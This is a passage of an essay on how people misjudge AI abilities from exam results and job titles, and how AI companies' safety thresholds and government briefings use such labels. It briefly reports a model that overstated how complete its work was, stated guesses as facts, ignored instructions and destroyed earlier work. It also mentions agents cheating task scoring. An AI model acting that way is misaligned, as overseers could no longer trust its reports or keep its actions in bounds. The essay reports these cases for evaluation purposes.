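Projection also affects how people divide work between themselves and an AI system. Suppose there are two kinds of task, and a user believes that one ability explains performance on both. If she sees the system beat people at one kind, she will expect it to beat them at the other. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under complete projection (λ = 1), splitting the work is never a stable outcome, even when it would be the most profitable. An outcome is stable if the user's choice suits her belief and that belief is the one that best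 fits the results she sees. She therefore ends up delegating everything or nothing. If she delegates nothing, she never sees the system succeed, so even absurd pessimism can last indefinitely. Their model predicts that as the technology improves, people will adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

An experiment tested part of this with two sets of mathematics questions:

| Questions | People's success | AI's success |
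|---|---|---|
| Grade-school level | 78% | 66% |
| High-school level | 23% | 66% |

Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, and saw the result of each. They then assigned ten grade-school questions and ten high-school questions to people or the AI. Giving the grade-school questions to people and the high-school questions to the AI produces an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 when the AI answers everything and 10.1 when people do.

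Half of the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-looking logo whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Their instructions used the active voice to describe what Morgan did. The others worked with a "black box", and their instructions avoided any human reference. More participants gave all the work to Morgan (34%) than to the black box (15%), and fewer split the work correctly with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

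These figures come from only 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 also gave the AI everything less often in the black-box condition, but didn't choose the best split more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample had misjudged which questions people find hard, so they told the second sample each question's level. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations, although the effect remained when the researchers adjusted for that. The two presentations differed in so many ways that it's unclear whether the name, the logo or the wording mattered most.

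Over-reliance also lowered scores less than under-reliance did here. Someone who gave the AI every question got 1.2 fewer right answers out of 20 than with the best split of questions between person and AI, while someone who refused to use it got 4.3 fewer.

### When a mistake looks stupid

People can also project similarity, assuming that a machine will handle two questions alike if the questions seem alike to them. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to answers that the website's staff have checked. If it picks the wrong match, the parent gets sound advice about a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might read about where in the car to install one, or about the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but only the first is a mistake one could imagine a person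 making.

In one experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw five real exchanges with a chatbot called Dewey. The first three answers were useful, and the last two were useless. One group saw useless answers that a person might have given, while the other saw equally useless ones that were harder to understand as human mistakes. Expectations of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more in the second group than in the first, and trust fell 75% more.

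At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the understandable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the strange ones. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second had used it. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is stronger evidence than the later use.

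Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those who were put off by its strange mistakes were probably turning down a good source of advice.

### How a better model can serve people worse

Mathematics questions differ mainly in difficulty, but questions to a general chatbot also differ in subject, ranging across law, cookery and football. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalize across subjects. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The researchers use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that turns what people have seen into what they expect.

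The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change it and used more of those. The program predicts that a right answer about a television sitcom has little effect on people's expectations about arithmetic. It also predicts that people will revise an estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

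Vafa and colleagues use an example to show how a more capable model can produce worse results. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic but wrongly assumes that the second can do all mathematics.

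Suppose she has ten questions of each type. She gives the weaker model only the ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. She gives the stronger model all thirty and gets twenty right and ten wrong. If a wrong answer hurts her more than a right one helps, she is better off with the weaker model, even though the stronger model can answer every question the weaker one can, and more.

The team then scored eight real models on how well their successes matched people's expectations. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 did best, with 0.569 out of 1, and the much smaller Alpaca 7B did worst, with 0.466. For users who demand 99% confidence, GPT-4 did worst, with 0.379, while Alpaca scored 0.392.

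The reversal is smaller than it sounds. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that were wrong. The figures therefore mean that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of success on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca 61% on the ones it got wrong. A one-point difference from 500 sampled pairs is weak evidence, and the trained program estimated what people would believe. The score also doesn't reflect that GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers. The calculus example is still valid, but these results don't show that GPT-4 was a worse choice for careful users.

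### Expecting one general ability

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people expect ability in one topic to predict ability in another more strongly for an AI system than for a person. In the study, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an AI system. The researchers matched the human and AI partners for accuracy in each topic.

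Participants who never learned the true scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. The other participants saw the true scores after each set, but by the last set they still rated a strong AI partner about 0.6 questions above an equally accurate human.

Participants also expected the AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the actual patterns were nearly identical. The researchers call this a "general intelligence" bias. Participants noticed some differences between topics, but too few. Their estimates stayed near the AI's overall average, so they overestimated it where it was weak and underestimated it where it was strong.

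The researchers chose a model separately for each topic to match the human partners, so the "AI system" was really several models. The study is good evidence about what people expect of a machine, but not about how unevenly a single real model performs.

When a decision has no right answer, a user has to predict what a system will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), participants made choices about risk, waiting for money, generosity and strategic games. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

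Participants' predictions also resembled their own choices. Someone who disliked risk tended to expect GPT-4o to choose cautiously. Predictions about other people resembled participants' own choices about as strongly, but were considerably more accurate. He and colleagues found no evidence that experience with generative AI helped participants make better predictions. In their theoretical model, people with unusual tastes can fare better than others because they are less likely to assume that a machine shares their tastes, and so less likely to let it decide for them.

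A title such as "financial adviser" may strengthen this assumption, since clients expect an adviser to learn what they want. The experiment used no titles, so it didn't test this.

### The case for generalizing

Some generalization is justified, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed data from a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, covering 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings), each scored on the same 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. At that correlation, a configuration at the 90th percentile on one benchmark should be at about the 84th on another.

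Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require a series of tools. A buyer would benefit from knowing whether the other tests predict scores on these four. Zhu held out each of the four in turn and predicted models' scores on it from their average score on the remaining eleven. The average explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and a more detailed description of each model's strengths explained 81%.

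Other studies also suggest that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single capability score predicts most benchmark results well. Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) mentions one study with an average correlation of 0.56 and another in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation.

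By this measure, abilities are more strongly correlated in AI models than in people. The trivia players who expected the AI to have one general ability therefore had some basis for doing so, even if they were wrong about that particular AI.

Part of the correlation reflects progress, because newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. Someone choosing between two models from the same month may therefore learn less from one benchmark about the others than they would expect from a correlation of 0.79. When Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was so large that the true drop could be zero.

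Krakauer adds that companies train their models on overlapping collections of text and work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. Neither practice has a close parallel in psychological testing of people. Krakauer also found signs that models have begun to specialize. On four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group has only four models, so this is weak evidence at best.

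### A rank among models is not a success rate

More fundamentally, these correlations can't justify the inference that people draw from a credential. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on one task, and 10%, 20% and 30% on another. The correlation is 1, but the best model still fails 70% of the second task. A buyer can use a correlation across models to decide which one to choose, but not to judge whether that model will do the job, which is what she wants to know when she hears "PhD-level".

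Counting zeros is a real example of this. The best of the 23 models may well have been the best at counting too, but the models averaged 27.2%, so most were poor at it. Success rates differed just as widely for OpenAI's agents, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for serving code.

How hard people find a task is a useful guide to a model's success rate if the model tends to fail on the same tasks as people, as some models do. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles for which all three judgements were wrong and 46.8% of those for which all three were right. But the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles for which all three were wrong, so a user who relied on human difficulty would have given up on many puzzles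 that this model could solve.

On other tasks, models do not show the human pattern of scoring lower as questions get harder. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, but on topics unfamiliar to the models, the models stayed close to chance at every level. A person who can answer an expert question about a subject can almost certainly answer a beginner one, and even a person who knows almost nothing about it has usually picked up a few easy facts, which models can apparently lack. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a smaller example from Japanese quizzes, where 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" but GPT-4o often answered "torch".

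### Newer models and easy tasks

In July 2025, models still made many mistakes on easy problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed famous logic and mathematics puzzles to make their answers trivial. Leading models, including those that reason at length before answering, solved the originals but tended to fail the trivial versions, often because they had memorized the originals.

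The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The Google team wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four near-copies. The team asked 18 models each question six times. The table shows how often four of the models were right on a single attempt, and how often they would get a whole family right with four attempts at each question.

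| Model | Single attempt | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

In both pairs, the newer version fails less often. Claude's failure rate on single attempts fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. The team finished writing the questions before any of the four models came out, so it can't have written them to make the older versions fail.

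The failure rates would be lower still on ordinary easy questions, because the team kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it. The leading models now do better on these questions than the people tested, who answered 90.8% correctly working alone with pen and paper, although the people saw only one question from each family.

However, people and models find different tasks easy. Across 19 types of task, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the tasks on which models were least accurate. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. The negative correlation may partly result from the search for questions on which models fail, so it shouldn't be applied to everyday work.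 The Dutch puzzles show that the correlation can also be positive.

A single failure also did not reliably predict failure on the next question. When one of the better models made a mistake in a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one of them and solved the other three on every attempt. A user who concludes from one silly mistake that the model can't count will usually be wrong, but a model that counts correctly in one picture may still fail on another.

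These results probably mean that underrating AI now matters more than overrating it. ChatGPT 3.5 failed about a fifth of the easiest mathematics questions in 2023, so people who trusted it with easy work were often disappointed. The top five models in *Humanity's First Exam* fail 2–4% of attempts. If people still expect much less of AI on hard questions than on easy ones, as they did in 2023, they now mostly underrate it, except on tasks that involve pictures. This is a guess, because Dreyfuss and Raux measured expectations of a much older model.

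### From a solved problem to a title

Experiments support most of the argument about labels as it applies to exam results. People raise their expectations most after seeing an AI system solve something that humans find hard, and a professional exam is hard for humans. They also expect an AI's abilities to be more alike than they are, and many assign work based on that expectation. Saying that a system "passed the bar exam" therefore very likely raises expectations for tasks the exam never covered.

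That last step remains an inference, because participants in these experiments saw answers, scores or example conversations, and nobody told them that the system had a degree, licence or rank. Participants in the experiments on titles saw different descriptions of the system but were not asked to predict its success on particular tasks. A title could affect predictions more than one solved problem does, because it describes the whole system and suggests years of training, or less, because people may discount a company's praise of its own product.

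The studies also suggest different answers about how widely the label "PhD-level" would raise people's expectations of an AI system. If people believe in one general ability, the label should make them expect better spelling and bookkeeping as well as better physics. If they treat unrelated subjects separately, as most of the random question pairs in the survey by Vafa and colleagues suggest, it should raise their expectations for bookkeeping much less.

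## Human job levels in safety thresholds and government briefings

AI companies use job levels in their safety rules as well as in their publicity. The rules set thresholds, levels of ability at which a company must take extra precautions, and some thresholds compare a model with an employee. If people inside the company disagree about what that employee can do, they may also disagree about whether the precautions are required.

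### From one researcher to the whole research staff

The best-known job-level thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research, because new dangers could then appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' position in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

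Anthropic has changed its wording more. In March 2025 it adopted two thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and the ability to accelerate AI development dramatically. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a single threshold, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

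| Threshold | Human level or rate | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | An entry-level researcher | A written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals |
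| Anthropic, July 2026 | The whole research staff, or twice the earlier pace | Stronger monitoring and security, and outside review if the public risk report omits important details |

The consequences of crossing Anthropic's threshold have changed too. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required the company to have certain safeguards in place at each level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. The human level in the threshold therefore rose at the same time as the threshold became less binding.

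A model that could do the job of every new researcher at Anthropic, but not of the senior ones, would have crossed the old threshold but would fail the new staffing test. A model that did nearly everything better than the staff but lacked one essential skill would also fail the new test. Uneven performance can therefore keep a system below such a threshold for a long time. OpenAI's High level instead compares the model's impact with an engineer's, so a model with uneven skills can reach it without being able to do the engineer's job.

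The job titles can't be ranked on a single scale, either. In OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, "intern" described the tasks the system could carry out, while High describes how much a system helps researchers. A few tireless interns could plausibly help as much as one good engineer, so the announcement doesn't imply that the system was still below High, even though "intern" sounds junior to "mid-career research engineer".

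### How Anthropic ruled out an entry-level researcher

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic started with automated tests of research skill, but Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them, according to the system card quoted in *The Memo* (2026), so they no longer helped to rule out that the model had reached this threshold.

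Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", the company's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it. Five gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

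The outside evaluator METR describes several problems with this procedure in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey's introduction stated that employees' answers would help rule the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each estimated a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as sixteen who each estimated a 1% chance. A company would presumably want to prepare very differently in the two cases.

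METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It based this largely on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research.

By Anthropic's own account, some of its employees had different thresholds in mind, although they worked alongside L4 researchers and had the definition in front of them. The job title leaves at least three things open:

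- **Which worker.** An average new researcher and the best one of the year may both be L4s.
- **Which tasks.** One employee may picture running experiments, and another may include noticing that an experiment isn't worth running.
- **How much supervision.** New researchers have managers who correct them. A "drop-in replacement" presumably gets the same help, but a model that needs twice as much could look like a replacement to one respondent and a burden to another.

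Employees' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 increased their productivity also varied widely, from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. If half of a company's researchers really get at least twice as much done, the effect might resemble giving each of them an assistant, which is close to OpenAI's High level. The same evidence could then meet one company's threshold but not the other's. However, METR doubts that people can estimate such effects accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools were much weaker than Opus 4.6, so the trial is evidence about how well people assess their own productivity, not about the current speed-up.

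Despite these problems, the threshold affected Anthropic's decisions. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. The ambiguous job title led to more caution here, but only because Anthropic chose to respond to its own uncertainty cautiously.

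### Replacing the title with a rate of progress

Anthropic's newer test asks how fast AI is improving, which doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a researcher. "Double the rate" means as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Two such years bring 9 × 9, or 81. For other rates:

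- gain in one year = 9 to the power *a*, where *a* is the acceleration
- with a = 1.4, the gain is about 22-fold
- with a = 1.9, about 65-fold
- with a = 2, 81-fold

Doubling researchers' productivity is usually easier than doubling the rate of progress, since twice as much research doesn't necessarily bring twice as much progress. The July 2026 revision adds another condition. Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and keep overall progress constant, even if progress would be far slower without them.

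Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, explains how the company applied both tests. The most important evidence for the staffing test came from employees' extensive use of the model in their own work. They found that it often stated guesses as facts even when they were easy to check, exaggerated how complete its work was, ignored key instructions and sometimes destroyed its earlier work. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". That phrase leaves open how close the model was to replacing junior ones, which was the central question under the old threshold.

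Anthropic also used an internal test called CoBench, in which a model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on some past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Because CoBench covers only one part of the job, a high score wouldn't prove that a model could replace anyone, but a low score is good evidence that it can't.

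The test of speed was also hard to settle. Anthropic's public risk report of August said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

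That review was part of a larger assessment, for which METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

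Numbers can lose their qualifiers in the press, just as titles do. AP (2026) summarized the story by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and left out the restriction to well-defined tasks.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3. He describes the company's risk decisions generally as "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them are good. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's objection, because AI can double the speed of research without replacing the researchers. METR had made the same point about the old threshold,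 saying that progress could still speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction.

I think the rate is the better threshold, even though the estimates fall on both sides of two, because people who disagree about it can at least say what data would settle the question. Disagreements about "entry-level researcher" may only be about what the term means.

OpenAI's equivalent figure is much higher, at five times the 2024 pace. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the Critical threshold, argues that this is too permissive, and also too vague because OpenAI defines neither a "generational improvement" nor "several months". It also points out that OpenAI itself judges whether a model meets the threshold. A safety group inside the company makes a recommendation, executives accept or reject it, and a board committee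 oversees them.

Thresholds without job titles can be unclear too. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking lists tasks, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a demand that OpenAI explain how the threshold worked if recent events hadn't crossed it. OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in a new model. Listing tasks makes a dispute more specific, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

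### Degrees in the rules on biological weapons

The rules on weapons also mention qualifications, but mostly to describe the person using the AI. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns systems that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make a known weapon. OpenAI's High level similarly concerns help for novices with a basic relevant technical background, measured against the tools available in 2021.

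A degree is a rough measure here too. Computer science and microbiology graduates both have undergraduate STEM degrees, but the microbiology graduates would need much less help, so a test's result depends on which of them the company recruits.

Anthropic's second threshold does compare the AI with an expert. A model crosses it if a team could develop a new weapon using the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be a few hundred. The company imagines a team that already has millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top universities, so the model would have to supply expertise beyond that of a recent doctorate.

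Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 against this threshold and decided that it could not replace a leading specialist, despite its high rank among humans in one test. In that test, the model had to predict how well unfamiliar RNA sequences would work and design better ones. It beat the 75th percentile of human participants at design and the 90th at prediction, and Anthropic concluded that it matched the top performers in the US labour market on such tasks. But experts who worked with the model found that it rarely came up with anything new, built on weak questions instead of challenging them, and made overly optimistic plans.

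In a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no submission had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the threshold, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it.

### Expert comparisons in official reports

Governments also receive comparisons between AI and human skill levels from bodies with no product to sell. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models for the British government. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, sorts hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. On average, models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more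 than ten years of experience. In biology and chemistry, it found that models had overtaken people with doctorates on questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

These labels are more useful than "PhD-level" alone because the institute attaches them to tasks and gives success rates. An official can see that "apprentice-level" meant succeeding about half the time. The expert label is easier to misread as a claim about everything a person learns in ten years.

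The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 30 countries backed, appeared in February. It states that leading systems had exceeded doctoral-level experts on science benchmarks, but that their performance was "jagged" and they still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. It also warns that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. The report estimates that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. An official who still relied on that estimate in December 2026 would badly underestimate the technology.

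### Forecasts for governments

Companies use the most impressive human comparisons when they tell governments what AI will be able to do. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan, Anthropic predicted that AI systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Its examples were biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering, though the last three have no Nobel Prize. Anthropic used the forecast to support its requests, which included tighter controls on chip exports, government testing of models and a large expansion of the power supply.

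The forecast has held up better in mathematics than in biology. In mathematics it now looks modest, since Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In biology, the weaknesses Anthropic reported in September, above all a lack of new ideas, are in the abilities that win scientists Nobel Prizes. An official who had planned for equal progress across the sciences would have expected too little in mathematics and too much in biology.

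Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already described such systems as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in an October 2024 essay. He repeated the phrase in February 2025 in a statement to governments about the Paris AI summit. Unlike "PhD-level" or "intern", the phrase conveys scale because it describes a population of workers. It also suggests a foreign power, which is useful for getting security officials' attention. However, it gives little indication of which tasks the systems would find difficult.

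In January 2025, Axios reported that a leading company was expected to announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" and that Sam Altman would brief US officials behind closed doors on 30 January. A day after the report, Altman wrote on X that the hype was out of control and told people to cut their expectations a hundredfold. Without a transcript, people who weren't at the briefing can't tell whether officials heard the doctoral comparison or the call for lower expectations.

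That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described current systems as "80% of the way to an AI researcher", rather than 20%. The percentage is not based on a defined scale. If the last fifth of a researcher's ability is choosing worthwhile problems, it may take longer to develop than the rest. The document also gave officials a more definite comparison, that AI had gone from programming tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour. It acknowledged that the systems have serious weaknesses.

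OpenAI then recommended almost no additional regulation for systems at the current level, and close cooperation with governments if superintelligence arrives. The comparison with a researcher makes future systems sound momentous, while the advice largely spares the company's existing products from new rules. The advice may still be right, but officials should judge it separately from the comparison.

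### For and against human levels in policy

The best reason to use human job levels in policy is that they stay useful longer than tests do. A company has to set a threshold years before it knows which benchmarks its models will have mastered, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show whether a model has reached the threshold. Opus 4.6 made most of Anthropic's automated tests useless, but people could still ask whether it could replace a researcher. Legislators can also discuss the consequences of automating a research department without learning what a benchmark measures.

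Critics reply that the comparisons come from companies with something to sell. A September 2026 column in MIT Technology Review urged politicians to treat such claims sceptically, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026). The column criticised Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos found software flaws better than most cybersecurity experts. The columnists argued that such claims often look weaker once independent specialists examine them. They cited security experts who blamed recent AI break-ins mainly on OpenAI's neglect of basic precautions, and mathematicians who found OpenAI's results less original than they first seemed. They also objected that phrases such as "superintelligence" draw attention away from the companies responsible.

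The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis undermined the mathematical part of this argument within two months. The security part is incomplete, since poor precautions explain why a break-in was possible but not how a model was able to carry it out. The columnists' advice to consult specialists instead of press releases is much stronger, because it holds even though companies don't always exaggerate. In August 2026 Anthropic's public statement made the acceleration of its research sound smaller than its private report did, and the public learned this only because METR had read both.

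### Repeated phrases and changed decisions

California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, also uses an expert comparison. It requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines to include a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law doesn't define "expert-level", so developers and regulators will have to work out whether the expert is a graduate student, a weapons scientist or someone in between.

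The phrase's legal consequences aren't evidence that the companies' labels persuaded anyone. Concern about AI and weapons of mass destruction predates the "PhD-level" campaign, and legislators might have passed the same law with different wording. To show that a label changed a decision, researchers would have to compare officials who heard it with similar officials who didn't.

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy and randomly varied the content. Legislators engaged with stories at least as much as with technical information, and they engaged with both more than with a message that mainly introduced the organization behind the emails. A vivid phrase such as "country of geniuses" may therefore get a legislator's attention as effectively as a table of results. But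 the researchers measured responses such as clicks on links. They didn't measure votes or beliefs about what AI could do, or test comparisons to human job levels.

In a similar experiment, researchers could give one group of officials a title such as "expert-level", a second group the success rates behind it, and a third group both. They could then ask each official which tasks they would let the system do and how much they would spend on guarding against it. The answers would show whether the title makes officials too trusting of the system, too frightened of it, or both, which can't be learned by counting how often a phrase appears in speeches.

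## Task times, success rates and confidence statements as replacements for titles

Companies and officials can already use more exact descriptions than "expert-level". METR rates AI systems by the length of task they can complete, OpenAI has published its agents' success rates by type of task, and researchers have had chatbots state how sure they are of each answer. Each approach gives listeners information that a title leaves out, although task lengths are nearly as easy to misread as titles.

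### Measuring difficulty in human working time

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person needs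 an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times of the people who tested the task.

The agent then attempts each task six times, which comes to about 1,000 attempts. Reviewers look for attempts in which it cheated the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. One way to write it is:

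- p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which *p* is 80%.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is an old model but a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, gives its 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Those two points are enough to fix the curve, with *b* at about 0.81:

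| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

A company could therefore truthfully say that GPT-5 does two-hour tasks, or that it does 25-minute tasks, depending on how much failure its customers will tolerate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also points out this gap. If the curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

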